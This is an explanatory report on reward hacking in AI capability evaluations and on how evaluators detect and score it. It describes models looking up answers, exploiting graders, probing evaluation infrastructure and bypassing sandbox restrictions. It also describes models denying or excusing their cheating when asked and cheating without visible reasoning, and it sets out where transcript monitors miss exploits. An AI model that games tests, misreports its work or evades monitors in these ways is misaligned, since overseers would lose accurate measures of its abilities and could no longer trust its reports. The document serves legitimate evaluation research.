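After finding that models had looked up answers, CAISI decided to run its coding evaluations fully offline. Its cyber evaluations still let models install software packages and visit approved websites. Models had used the internet mostly to install software, but on cyber challenges they had also read documentation and "cheat sheets" (short reference guides) and looked up numbers in FactorDB, a public database of factorisations that helps with some cryptography problems. CAISI considers all these uses legitimate. If the approved sites did not include FactorDB, a model might fail a problem that it could solve easily in real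 use.

CAISI acknowledges a trade-off between preventing cheating and measuring the most a model can do. Full internet access may be necessary for some tasks, or may be the most realistic way to measure the "ceiling" of a model's capabilities. Other tasks don't need the internet, so the risk of cheating outweighs any benefit of access. CAISI plans to keep monitoring what models try to access so that it can adjust the restrictions.

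Running coding tests offline seems reasonable, as long as the evaluator first installs everything the model will need. If CAISI overlooked a required package, a model might fail for a reason unrelated to its coding ability.

The wording of a rule can also make a score too low. CAISI's old instructions for CVE-Bench limited models to the information, files and machines provided, and told them they would fail if they looked up public exploits or further details of the vulnerability. CAISI decided that this was too broad, because human researchers often download a target's source code and it considered it reasonable for a model to do the same. The old instructions were also too loose, since they did not require the model to use the named vulnerability. The new ones do, and they allow the model to download and inspect the source code, but not to look up detailed analyses of the vulnerability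 or code that exploits it.

An unnecessary restriction lowers the scores of only the models that obey it, so a comparison between two models may partly measure how obedient they are. For this reason, CAISI recommends that a prompt state all the rules the evaluator intends to enforce, and no others. CAISI also found that clearer rules led to fewer false alarms when it reviewed transcripts. An undetected false alarm could make a score too low by turning an honest pass into a failure.

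### Scores before and after a repair

Zhu, Kellermann and Kang, in *CVE-Bench v2.0*, repaired three tasks that required an agent to make a web application send a request to a forbidden server. The old grader checked only whether something had contacted that server, and an agent based on GPT-4o repeatedly passed one task by contacting it directly. After the researchers changed the server to accept traffic only from the application, agents' success rates fell by up to 10%. The change probably removed few legitimate passes, if any, because it blocked only a route that bypassed the application.

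Their other major repair is harder to interpret. Nine tasks involved an attack called time-based SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts a command that makes a database pause, then works out what the database contains from how long it takes to respond. The old grader searched the database log for the pause command, so an agent could pass by putting the command in a part of the query that never ran. The new grader requires the agent to extract data from a specific column, and success rates fell by up to 32.5%.

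Zhu and colleagues attribute both falls to the prevention of cheating. But extracting data is more work than making the database pause, so an agent that had honestly caused a pause would have passed the old version but might fail the new one. The new standard better matches what the tasks were supposed to measure, but the 32.5% may include some agents with real but limited skill as well as those that had used the loophole.

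Some of the smaller changes in version 2.0 also restrict what an agent can attack. Several tasks use the same version of a program with more than one known vulnerability, so the team limited or disabled a settings function to prevent an agent from solving all of those tasks at once. This makes each task a cleaner test of one vulnerability, but it may also block an agent that would have broken in through another flaw in the program, as a real attacker might. Other changes, such as longer time limits and a fix for cases where the grader and the application started in the wrong order, probably raised scores.

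The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* describes two kinds of repair that can move scores in opposite directions. Poolside removed leaked code history, which can lower a score by taking away answers. It also fixed unreliable graders, including some that could fail because an outside software registry limited the number of requests. Those fixes can raise a score by restoring passes that the model had earned. Poolside ran all its reported evaluations on the patched versions, so the scores do not show how much either repair changed the results.

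The repairs also make it harder to compare scores with those of other models. Poolside took most competitors' scores from their developers' announcements, and those developers may have used the original benchmarks, which still had the leaks. On SWE-bench Verified, Laguna M.1 scored 74.6%, against 76.2% for Alibaba's Qwen3.5. If Qwen3.5's score included some copied fixes, Laguna could look weaker only because Poolside tested it more strictly.

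Removing code history can also make a score too low, because programmers often read a project's past changes to find out how a bug arose. An evaluator can remove the answer and keep this information by deleting only the changes made after the bug report. Deleting the entire history removes both.

### Broken tasks that look like inability

A flaw in the environment can also make an honest pass impossible, for example when the instructions are ambiguous or the task requires a tool that the model does not have. This is not an exploit, because the model has broken no rule and gained nothing from the flaw. Evaluators should therefore repair the task or remove it for every model, rather than rescore one model's run.

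METR looked for such tasks in its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation by reading many of the failed runs of an earlier version of the model, and found seven problematic tasks. Excluding them raised GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 50% time horizon by about 28%, from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR considered this small compared with the statistical uncertainty (1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes) and did not change its risk assessment.

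GPT-5's horizon also rose by about 28% when METR removed the same tasks. The broken tasks therefore made both models look less capable without changing the comparison between them. This kind of error matters less for judging whether the newer model is better than for judging whether a model has reached a fixed level of ability.

Broken tasks can matter more at the top of a test's range. METR estimated the longest horizon its tasks could measure by imagining an agent that matched the best model on each task. This agent's horizon was about 10 hours on the full set and 15 hours and 35 minutes without the seven broken tasks. METR warns that these figures are much too high for any real model, because they use the luckiest result on every task and may include exploits. Still, they suggest that a few broken tasks could hide a good deal of progress by very capable models.

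The same applies to tests that demand near-perfect reliability. If two tasks in every hundred are impossible, no model can honestly pass more than 98%. METR says it does not publish a horizon for 99% success partly because potentially broken tasks would influence it.

Sometimes the task is sound but the grader rejects correct answers. This happened in a second, unrelated benchmark named *CVE-Bench*, which tests whether models can repair security flaws rather than attack them. Its creator tested five models on 20 real vulnerabilities and later found that five of the security tests had rejected valid fixes. The corrected version of *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated* (May 2026) reports that repairing the tests raised each model's score by 3 to 7 points. The ranking stayed the same, but some differences between models from different developers became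 statistically significant.

Broken tasks and exploits can also occur together. AISI once accidentally misconfigured a cyber task, making it impossible to solve, and the model being tested persistently tried to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure instead. A reviewer who saw only these attempts might conclude that the model had wasted its effort on cheating, when no honest attempt could have passed.

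A search for broken tasks can itself bias a score if it covers only failed runs, which is why METR calls its own review "highly biased". Suppose a model passes 50 of 100 tasks, but five of the passes come from graders that accept wrong answers and five of the failures come from impossible tasks. If a reviewer removes all ten faulty tasks, the model has passed 45 of 90, or 50%. A reviewer who reads only the failures will find the five impossible tasks but not the five false passes, and the score will rise to 50 of 95, or about 53%.

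Reviews that look for exploits only among passing runs have the opposite bias, because they can only remove passes. To correct a score in both directions, an evaluator has to read both passing and failing runs and look for faulty tasks and graders in each. METR did part of this for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, since it also searched the model's runs for exploits and marked 14 runs as failures. When it counted successful exploits as legitimate and left out the seven broken tasks, the time horizon was about 5 hours and 15 minutes, nearly twice the published figure. METR still considered that far from concerning, but a difference of this size could change the decision for a model closer to a capability threshold.

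## How evaluators find exploited runs

Evaluators use keyword searches, unusual scores or a monitor (a language model prompted to read transcripts and flag suspected exploits) to narrow thousands of pages of transcripts down to a few suspicious runs. People then read these runs and decide how to label each one. Evaluators find it hardest to establish how many exploits this process misses.

### Collecting and searching the transcripts

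Auditors can find only what the harness recorded, which for some models includes their reasoning. In 2025 AISI examined 6,390 transcripts from its cyber evaluations, covering nine models' attempts at 71 capture-the-flag tasks. Many of the transcripts were longer than 10,000 words.

Staff read a sample of failed runs, then used simple statistics and keyword searches to find out how common each problem was. They looked for runs with only one message from the model, which would have meant that it had guessed the flag at once or that the grader was broken, and found none. They also found that about 30% of one model's transcripts were unusually long, at around 800 messages. Almost all of the model's messages in these runs were refusals, typically entered through the tool for submitting flags. The grader had recorded the runs as failures even though the model had never tried the tasks.

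This review looked for faults in general, but similar searches can find exploits. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, suggest reading successful runs that took suspiciously few steps, and runs by a model that solved hard tasks while failing easier ones. (The guide's authors come from AISI, CAISI, METR and several other organisations.)

Keyword searches are fast, but they depend on the model's choice of words. In the guide's worked example, a search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found some refusals but missed others that models phrased differently. Exploits are probably harder to find this way, because a model can tamper with a timer without mentioning it.

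### Why unusual scores help only on some tasks

METR began its audit of o3's RE-Bench runs by checking unusually high scores, because an exploit on a numerically scored task can produce a result far above any honest one. This does not work on HCAST, where many tasks are pass-or-fail and no score can exceed 1, so an exploited pass gets the same score as an honest one. For HCAST, METR instead used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a monitor, prompting it to look for cheating, point to the messages involved and estimate how likely it was that the model had cheated on purpose. Both methods raised many false alarms, so METR used them only to choose which runs to read.

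METR also compared the two methods on RE-Bench runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both methods found the same two runs with exploits. Only the monitor found another two, and only the search for high scores found one more.

These numbers allow a rough estimate of how many exploits neither method found. The monitor caught two of the three exploits found by the search for high scores. If it catches two thirds of all exploits, the four it found imply a total of six, one more than the two methods found together. But this assumes that the methods miss exploits independently. Both may miss the subtle ones, which would make the true total higher. Five exploits are also too few for a reliable estimate. METR concluded that it might have significantly underestimated the amount of reward hacking.

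### How CAISI's monitor works

CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes a more elaborate system, in which three different language models review each transcript. Each model receives a rubric written for the benchmark being reviewed, which lists the known ways to cheat, gives examples of what to flag and what to leave alone, and has an "other" category for anything else. The model also receives the grader's recorded result and the intended solution, such as the official fix on SWE-bench Verified or a walkthrough on Cybench.

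For each kind of cheating it finds, each reviewer model returns a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. It separately marks cheating that led directly to a pass. CAISI counts a run as a detection if the three models' average confidence is at least 5.

Suppose the three models give a run confidences of 9, 6 and 2. The average is about 5.7, so CAISI counts it. If they give 8, 4 and 2, the average is about 4.7, and CAISI doesn't count the run despite one model's confidence of 8. Averaging reduces the effect of one model's occasional mistakes, but it can also miss an exploit that only one model detected.

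CAISI deliberately started with reviewer models that flagged too much. Early versions flagged, for example, any internet search or any successful solution that differed from the official one. Staff read these flags and narrowed the rubric, since it is easier to discard false alarms than to discover a kind of cheating that no reviewer has flagged. They paid particular attention to runs on which the reviewer models disagreed, often because a rule was unclear. They also saved their own labels to test later versions against.

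CAISI found that giving reviewer models the intended solution helped a great deal, especially on capture-the-flag tasks. Designers hide flags in so many ways that the models had often mistaken legitimate solutions for shortcuts. The models had also struggled to tell from the transcript whether a run had passed, so CAISI now tells them. CAISI's account gives no error rates for these changes, so we can't easily tell how much they helped.

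The rubric can only describe kinds of cheating that CAISI already knows about. Evaluators can catch a new exploit only through the "other" category or by comparing the run with the intended solution. The comparison seems the better safeguard, although it will also flag legitimate solutions that nobody had thought of.

Dubois and colleagues write that a monitor may miss something in the middle of a long transcript, report something that is not there, or start doing the task instead of reviewing it. They recommend splitting long transcripts into parts and requiring the monitor to cite the relevant passage. They also warn that language models sometimes favour the output of similar models, which is a reason to use monitors from more than one developer. Researchers have observed this bias mostly when models grade the quality of answers, so it may not apply to exploits.

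### Reviewing the flags and settling the label

At METR, language models, keyword searches and staff all flag runs, and several human reviewers then check the flags and decide on any rescoring. METR says an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, although the roughly 1,000 runs could in theory finish in about a day. The longer figure includes setting up the model, choosing a scaffold and restarting runs after breakdowns, so it is not clear how much of it is spent auditing runs.

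Some exploits are easy to recognise because the model describes what it is doing. Others require a reviewer who knows the task and can read the code closely, and METR worries that it may lose confidence in its own manual reviews as models improve. *Transect* (2026) presents a tool that can speed up review by turning a long transcript into an outline of the model's activities, with links to the original messages. If the outline shows that a model edited a test, for example, a reviewer can go straight to that passage and check the edit.

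Even a reviewer who understands what happened in a run may not know how to label it. One RE-Bench task allows the model to use only a small set of library operations. Models often used forbidden operations and scored very highly because the grader was bad at detecting them. METR could not tell whether the models had broken the rule on purpose or forgotten it, so it left the task out of its 2025 list of reward hacking. These runs would probably count under METR's June 2026 definition, which does not depend on intent.

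Evaluators must also decide whether using knowledge remembered from training counts as an exploit. On one CVE-Bench task, Claude Opus 4.6 broke in with a program's built-in secret key. It had not looked for the key in the environment and apparently remembered it from training. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, graded such cases from 0 (no evidence of a problem) to 3 (a clear violation that affects the result). A human attacker might well know the key too, and their human reviewer and both of their monitors gave this case a 1 because it could be fair use of public knowledge.

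Evaluators gave a 3 to a run on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce published research. GPT-5.4 had to run three scripts and report the labels of two lines in the final plot. It read the labels from the plotting code without running the scripts. The answer was correct, but the run gave no evidence about whether the model could reproduce the result.

### METR's audit of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

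The most informative published audit of a single model is METR's November 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR ran a monitor built on GPT-5 over 385 runs from HCAST and RE-Bench, and it flagged 27 (7%). Reviewers read all 27 and confirmed 14 as exploits. METR marked these 14 as failures, which shortened the model's time horizon.

Of the 27 runs the monitor flagged, 14 (52%) contained exploits. This is good enough for a filter, because reviewers had to read only 27 runs to find 14 exploits. Rescoring runs automatically would require a more accurate monitor, since almost half of these flags were wrong.

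METR also tested the monitor on exploits that METR had already found in other models' runs, and it caught 95% of them at a similar false-positive threshold. But the audit of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would have confirmed the same 14 exploits whether the monitor had caught 95% of the total and missed about one, or caught only half and missed 14.

There are good reasons to doubt that the 95% carries over. The collection contains only exploits that someone had already found, so it leaves out those that earlier monitors and reviewers missed, which are likely the hardest to detect. The exploits also came from other models. METR noted in 2025 that models described their exploits openly. A monitor may do well on such cases but fail when a newer model uses a different method or does not explain itself.

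Reading a random sample of unflagged runs would give better evidence. The monitor left 358 runs unflagged. If reviewers read 100 of these and found no exploits, they could conclude with 95% confidence that the other 258 contained no more than nine exploited runs. This assumes they recognise every exploit they read. Nine is still a large number compared with the 14 confirmed cases, so even a fairly large sample leaves considerable uncertainty. Dubois and colleagues recommend this kind of check for any monitor that reports only suspicious runs.

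METR used a similar monitor to look for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's reasoning. The monitor flagged seven runs, but reviewers judged them all to be false alarms. In an earlier test, it had caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging. The GPT-5.1-Codex-Max runs may have contained no sandbagging.

### Testing monitors against human labels

Mohl and colleagues tested monitors on several benchmarks and published the error rates. They used Inspect Scout, an open-source framework for analysing transcripts that AISI built with the company Meridian Labs. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* says CAISI helped shape its features. One of the monitors looked for runs in which the model had access to the answer or other information that let it skip the intended work. This category is broader than solution contamination because it also includes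 instructions that give too much away.

The team ran the monitor with two models and compared the results with human labels on 333 runs, adjusting for having deliberately chosen many flagged runs.

| Monitor | Problem runs it flagged | Sound runs it left alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 70% | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42% | 95% |
| Flag if either model flags | 75% | 80% |
| Combined score that favours agreement | 39% | 96% |

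The two models had identical prompts, so the choice of model matters a lot. Requiring both models to agree removed most false alarms but missed three in five problem runs. An evaluator who plans to read every flag should prefer the more sensitive combination, because people can discard false alarms but won't see the runs the monitor missed.

The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common exploits are. If 1.3% of 1,000 runs contain exploits, as in the main OWE-Bench evaluation, the GPT-5.4 monitor would catch nine of the 13 and raise about 158 false alarms, so only one flag in 18 would be correct. If 14% contain exploits, it would catch 98 of 140 and raise about 138 false alarms, so roughly two flags in five would be correct. The 52% in METR's audit therefore depends on how often GPT-5.1-Codex-Max used exploits as well as on the quality of the monitor.

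Results also varied between benchmarks. On CVE-Bench, the monitors flagged almost every run for possible access to the answer, probably because hacking tasks require the model to look for information it should not have. A separate rubric for each benchmark, like CAISI's, should reduce this problem.

The human labels are not fully reliable either. Mohl and colleagues acknowledge that their reviewers may have missed violations, particularly in long transcripts or difficult code. The reviewers could also see the monitors' output when they labelled these runs, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. Dubois and colleagues advise against showing reviewers this output for that reason. The true detection rates could therefore be lower than those in the table.

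Mohl and colleagues calculate that measuring a detection rate precisely requires about 100 confirmed violations, and they struggled to find that many even in a sample rich in flagged runs. If exploits were as rare as the confirmed ones in METR's audit (3.6% of runs), an evaluator would need to read about 2,750 randomly chosen runs to find 100. Showing that violations are uncommon takes far fewer runs. If reviewers who catch 80% of violations read 75 random runs and find none, they can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 5%.

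### Independent labels and planted exploits

Labels from a separate audit avoid the problem of reviewers who have seen the monitor's output. In *Open-Endedness Bench*, Shi, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested their method on PostTrainBench, where a model has ten hours to train a smaller model for a particular test. PostTrainBench's own auditors had already ruled on 90 of the 91 runs, looking for two violations: training on test questions and using a model the rules did not allow.

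Shi and colleagues' system first extracts the actions the agent took, each with an exact quotation that a program checks against the log. It then prompts a language model three times to judge whether a given action breaks a specific rule, and takes the majority answer. The language model never grades a whole transcript. This process is slow, with a median of 652 calls to the language model per run.

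The method flagged 10 of the 11 runs that the auditors had judged to be cheating. It missed the other because the run's record didn't include the script that created the training data, so no monitor could have found the script by reading that record. With only 11 cases, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 59% to nearly 100%.

It flagged 23 runs in total, so more than half of its flags did not match a cheating ruling. Some of these may be false alarms, but others may be correct, because Shi and colleagues also count practices that the auditors did not look for, such as rerunning the same recipe and keeping the luckiest result. Because of this difference, the auditors' rulings are not a useful measure of false alarms.

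Evaluators can also plant exploits themselves. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) added a simulated file system to a collection of text games. In Wordle, for example, they hid a file containing the target word. A program records whether the model opens the file, so no monitor or human reviewer has to decide what happened. Other games contain a deliberate bug in their code or, in two-player games, a file with the opponent's instructions.

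Roth and colleagues used this to measure how often models exploit the games. Across 12 models, the average rate ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast, with a series of three games counted as one attempt. An evaluator could also run a monitor over the transcripts and count how many of the planted exploits it missed.

The result would apply only to exploits similar to the planted ones. A monitor that always notices when a model opens a hidden file may still miss a subtle change to a scoring program. The labels are also exact only about what the model did, not about whether it cheated. Roth and colleagues accept that a model may open a file out of curiosity, and their main instructions do not say whether the model may look at other files. Some of these actions might not be cheating under AISI's definition.

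### AISI's study of five models

AISI's July 2026 study used a monitor to measure how often models try to cheat on its cyber evaluations without being told to. The monitor read each model's reasoning and actions, then labelled each action and the whole run. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates for all five models.

| Model | Runs with a detected attempt | Number of runs |
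|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% | 67 of 475 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% | 60 of 475, if the total is the same |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% | 54 of 475, if the total is the same |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% | 43 of 475, if the total is the same |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | 37 of 475, if the total is the same |

The Decoder gives the total number of runs, 475, only for GPT-5.4. The other four percentages all fit a whole number of runs out of 475, so AISI probably used the same total for each model. With 475 runs, chance could move GPT-5.4's rate by about three percentage points in either direction, so the differences between the three OpenAI models mean little.

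The models often searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems other than the target (including the one they were running on) or probed the evaluation software for the answer. Some tried several methods in one run. According to The Decoder, the OpenAI models mostly attacked other systems and searched the internet, while the Claude models tended to bypass the restrictions of their isolated environment. AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and its cheating rate, and suggests that training methods matter more.

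AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and tested it on examples of cheating that staff had found by hand. It describes the rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some attempts, but this is right only if false alarms are rare. If half of the monitor's flags were wrong, as in METR's audit, GPT-5.4's rate would be about 7% before adding any missed attempts. AISI's write-up does not quantify either kind of error, so the rates are better read as estimates that could be too high or too low.

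### Asking the model, or reading its reasoning

When AISI asked models whether they had cheated, which would be an easier way to find exploits, the models did not reliably admit what they had done. They described it as wrong less than half the time, and even when they acknowledged the action, they often said it was allowed.

On one task, METR showed o3 a plan to cheat that o3 had just written and asked whether the plan followed the user's intention. o3 answered no all ten times. But METR already knew about the exploit and asked about it directly, while an auditor looking for unknown exploits has to ask a general question. On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its exploits were what the user wanted.

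AISI also examined the models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, because the model determines when to reason in writing. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the cheating in 40% of cases. AISI did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so it left them out of this part of the study.

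Reasoning sometimes revealed an exploit but did not always prevent one. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning addressed whether using a particular interface would break the rules, but the model then took a different action that the rules also prohibited.

These results are less promising than METR's 2025 pilot with OpenAI. OpenAI ran METR's classifier over o3's reasoning from past queries, and METR confirmed that the flagged passages were about reward hacking. The pilot showed that a monitor can recognise an exploit when the model reasons about it openly. AISI's study suggests that newer models often don't reason openly about their exploits, so auditors also have to examine the models' actions.

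### AISI's claim about its published results

AISI reviewed the transcripts by hand and states that, to the best of its knowledge, "no model has successfully cheated (i.e. not been caught)" in the results it reports. If success means not being caught, AISI could only learn of a successful case by discovering it later. Readers can conclude that AISI looked for exploits and dealt with the ones it found, but there may be others it missed.

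AISI says it can "often" detect cheating by combining manual review with tools such as the monitor, but acknowledges that these methods may become less effective as models improve. It also warns that pressure to publish quickly could leave evaluators without enough time for the checks. The manual reviews are still a good reason to trust AISI's scores more than unaudited ones, particularly where an exploit would have been obvious. An estimate of how many exploits the reviewers miss would make the case for trusting them much stronger.

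### What outsiders can check

If transcripts are public, readers can check runs for exploits themselves instead of relying on the evaluator's audit. Many developers submit logs with their SWE-bench results, and the benchmark's public repository hosts them. When people discovered that models could find fixes in the code history, outsiders could use these logs to work out how much the loophole had affected the leaderboard.

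Transcripts can also reveal differences in how evaluators ran a test. CAISI had given models internet access on SWE-bench Verified, and learned from other evaluators' posted transcripts that those evaluators had not. The benchmark's documentation did not make clear which setup was correct. Shared logs also let researchers do new studies without running agents themselves. Shi and colleagues applied their method to 119 runs that other groups had already recorded.

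A successful transcript usually contains the solution to the task. If it is published, a later model might see it in training or find it online, and the evaluator could no longer trust that task. Developers may also have commercial reasons to keep transcripts private. CAISI suggests publishing transcripts for a representative subset of tasks and keeping the rest secret. If even that is impossible, it recommends describing the test configuration and how the evaluator looked for cheating. The evaluator has to choose the subset before the audit or at random to make it representative, since readers could learn nothing about exploits in the other runs from a selection of clean ones.

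## Three ways to score an exploited run

Once reviewers confirm that a run passed because of an exploit, the evaluator can count it as a failure, count it as a success or discard it. These choices can produce very different scores from the same transcripts.

Suppose a model attempts one task six times. It passes two runs without an exploit, passes three with one, and fails one without trying an exploit.

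| Treatment of the three exploited runs | Passes counted | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 2 of 6 | 33% |
| Count them as successes | 5 of 6 | 83% |
| Discard them | 2 of 3 | 67% |

The model's honest success rate could be any of these or something in between, depending on *q*, the chance that an exploiting run would have passed honestly. The model passed two runs honestly and would have passed another 3*q* on average without the exploit, so its honest success rate is (2 + 3*q*)/6.

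### What each rule assumes

Counting the exploited runs as failures gives the honest rate only if *q* is 0, which means the model would have failed all three. Counting them as successes gives the honest rate only if *q* is 1. Discarding them gives the honest rate if the model would have done as well on them as it did on the three runs without an exploit, where its pass rate was 2/3, which means *q* is also 2/3.

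Without the exploit, the exploited runs may not have passed as often as the others. A model may try the intended approach and turn to an exploit only when it gets stuck, so the exploited runs are the ones that were already going badly. If only one of the three exploited runs would have passed honestly (*q* = 1/3), the honest rate is 50% and discarding them overstates it by 17 percentage points. If the model instead takes the exploit immediately because it is quicker, and would otherwise have passed all three runs, the honest rate is 83% and discarding them understates it by 17 points. The transcript can help estimate *q*, since an exploit in the first few steps suggests a different value from one that follows hours of failed attempts.

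*q* also depends on what the exploit gave the model. In one METR run, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the task's hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. A model that has seen the tests may still have to write a working program, so a pass is some evidence of skill. Copying the answer shows much less of the skill the task was meant to test.

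If all six runs are exploited, discarding them leaves nothing to score. Counting them as failures gives 0% and as successes gives 100%, but the success rate without exploits could be anywhere in that range.

Losing a whole task in this way can also distort a model's average. Suppose a model attempts one easy task and one hard task six times each. It passes the easy task every time without exploits, and uses an exploit in every attempt at the hard one. Counting the exploits as failures gives an average of 50%. Discarding them removes the hard task and gives 100%, the same score as counting every exploit as a pass.

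Evaluators also have to decide how to score runs in which the model tries an exploit and fails. If the one failed run in the original example had included an attempted exploit, discarding every run with an attempt would leave two runs, both passes. The model would score 100%, higher than if the evaluator had counted every exploit as a success.

Undetected exploits count as passes under every rule. If reviewers found only two of the three exploits in the example, counting those two as failures would give 50% instead of 33%. Counting exploits as failures therefore gives a lower limit on the honest rate only if the audit caught every exploited run.

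### Running the task again after a repair

An evaluator can avoid guessing *q* by closing the loophole and running the task again. If the model passes three of six new runs, 50% is a direct estimate of its success rate without the exploit. That estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 88%. With 12 passes out of 24, the interval would be about 29% to 71%.

The evaluator should repeat all six runs, not just the three exploited ones. The model may have avoided exploits in the other three because those runs were going well, so keeping their results could inflate the score. If the model's true pass rate without exploits is 50%, repeating only the exploited runs would add an average of 1.5 passes to the two honest passes already recorded, for an average score of 58%.

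Rerunning the original task until the model happens not to use an exploit creates the same bias as discarding exploited runs, because the evaluator still keeps only the runs without exploits.

Reruns take time, and a careless repair may remove tools that the model could legitimately use. But only the affected tasks need to be rerun. If a model used exploits in every run of five tasks, rerunning each task six times would add 30 runs to the roughly one thousand already in a METR evaluation.

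### Why a few long tasks can move the time horizon so far

On an ordinary benchmark, the scoring rule can change the pass rate by no more than the share of runs that were exploited, as long as the evaluator keeps every run. A time horizon can change far more, because it comes from a curve fitted to the results. METR uses a logistic curve:

*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* − *b* log₂ *t*)))

Here *t* is the human time in minutes and *P*(*t*) is the predicted chance of success. *a* sets the chance of success on a one-minute task, and *b* sets how quickly the chance falls each time the task length doubles. The prediction is 50% when *a* − *b* log₂ *t* equals zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(*a*/*b*) minutes.

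If *a* is 3 and *b* is 0.6, the horizon is 2⁵, or 32 minutes. If *b* is 0.4, it is 2^7.5, or about 181 minutes. Because *a*/*b* is an exponent, a moderate change in the slope *b* can change the horizon several-fold. The table below keeps *a* at 3 and varies *b*.

| *b* | Predicted success on a 4-minute task | Predicted success on an 8-hour task | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 86% | 9% | 32 minutes |
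| 0.4 | 90% | 36% | about 3 hours |
| 0.25 | 92% | 68% | about 68 hours |
| 0.2 | 93% | 77% | about 546 hours |

The four curves give similar predictions for short tasks, so results on those tasks do little to distinguish between them. The results on long tasks largely determine which curve fits. Between the last two rows, predicted success on eight-hour tasks rises by only nine percentage points, but the horizon becomes eight times as long. If the evaluation included 60 runs of eight-hour tasks, rescoring about five of them could account for that difference. (METR's real fit adjusts *a* and *b* together and gives tasks different weights, so these numbers only illustrate the effect.)

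The same drop in success rate shortens the horizon more when the curve is flatter. Near the horizon, the predicted chance of success falls by about *b*/4 each time the task length doubles, which is 15 percentage points when *b* is 0.6 and 5 when *b* is 0.2. A rescoring that lowers success near the horizon by 10 points therefore shortens the horizon by about a third on the steeper curve and by about three quarters on the flatter one.

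A test suite can measure a horizon well only if it has enough tasks that the model fails. Lee explains this in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) with the example of Claude Opus 4.6. METR estimated the model's horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so there was little evidence of where its ability ended. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the expanded suite as nearly saturated.

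Exploits make this shortage worse. If an evaluator counts exploited runs as successes, some of the few remaining failures disappear, and the curve may cross 50% far beyond the length of the longest task. If the evaluator discards them, almost no long tasks may be left to fit the curve to.

### METR's results under different rules

Three OpenAI models have results under at least two scoring rules. METR published the results for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Smith reported those for GPT-5.4 in *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*.

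| Model | Exploits count as failures | Exploits discarded | Exploits count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | about 2 h 45 min | no figure | about 3 h 48 min |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 h | no figure | about 13 h |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 h (5 to 40 h) | 71 h (13 to 11,400 h) | more than 270 h |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. METR gave no interval for Sol's figure of more than 270 hours.

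For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR changed 14 of 385 runs from passes to failures. This lowered the pass rate across all 385 by less than four percentage points, but shortened the horizon by about 28% and reduced the upper end of the confidence interval from 10 hours to 6.

METR put the model's 80% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds four times in five, at about 30 minutes. With the 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, this implies that the curve's slope, *b*, was roughly 0.57. At that slope, a fall from 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes corresponds to a loss of about seven percentage points near the horizon. That is nearly twice the average loss across the 385 runs, so exploits were probably more common on longer tasks.

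The scoring rule mattered less for this model than the choice of tasks. Even the higher estimate of 3 hours 48 minutes was well inside the interval METR published with its main result (1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes).

The GPT-5.4 figures are less reliable. Smith's article is labelled AI-generated and attributes the results to an unnamed observer. It also describes the time horizon as how long a model can work on its own, which is a common misreading. METR added GPT-5.4 to its public chart on 10 April 2026, but the accompanying text does not discuss how another scoring rule would change the result.

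If the figures are right, whether GPT-5.4 ranks above or below Claude Opus 4.6 depends on the scoring rule. Smith compares GPT-5.4's 13 hours with about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, but the Opus figure uses the standard rule. A fair comparison would count both models' exploits as successes, which could raise Opus's figure too. The interval for Opus 4.6 is 5 to 66 hours, so neither ranking is reliable.

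For GPT-5.6 Sol, the choice of scoring rule changed the estimated time horizon by a factor of at least 24, compared with about 2.3 for GPT-5.4 and 1.4 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold. Sol was also capable enough for its horizon to depend on the longest tasks in the suite, where a few runs have the most influence. The published figures do not show how much each of these contributed to Sol's larger difference.

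According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, a score of 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos Preview, while a score of 270 hours would mean it had an even chance of completing a task that takes a person nearly seven working weeks.

### Why METR considered none of the Sol figures robust

METR does not regard any of its three estimates for Sol as a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. Each has a different weakness.

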